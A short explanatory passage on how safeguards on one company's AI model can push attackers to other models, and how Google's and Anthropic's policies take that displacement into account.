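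Blocking a route also changes what people and agents try next. If a filter on one company's model stops an attacker, the attacker may use another company's model or an open one. If three companies offer equally useful models and only one has a filter, that company may record hundreds of blocked attempts while the number of successful attacks stays the same.

The companies take this into account in their policies. Google's framework allows that releasing a model may add little risk when comparable models with weaker safeguards are already available. Anthropic gives a related reason for rewriting its policy in 2026: if one developer paused to build better protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy therefore separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.
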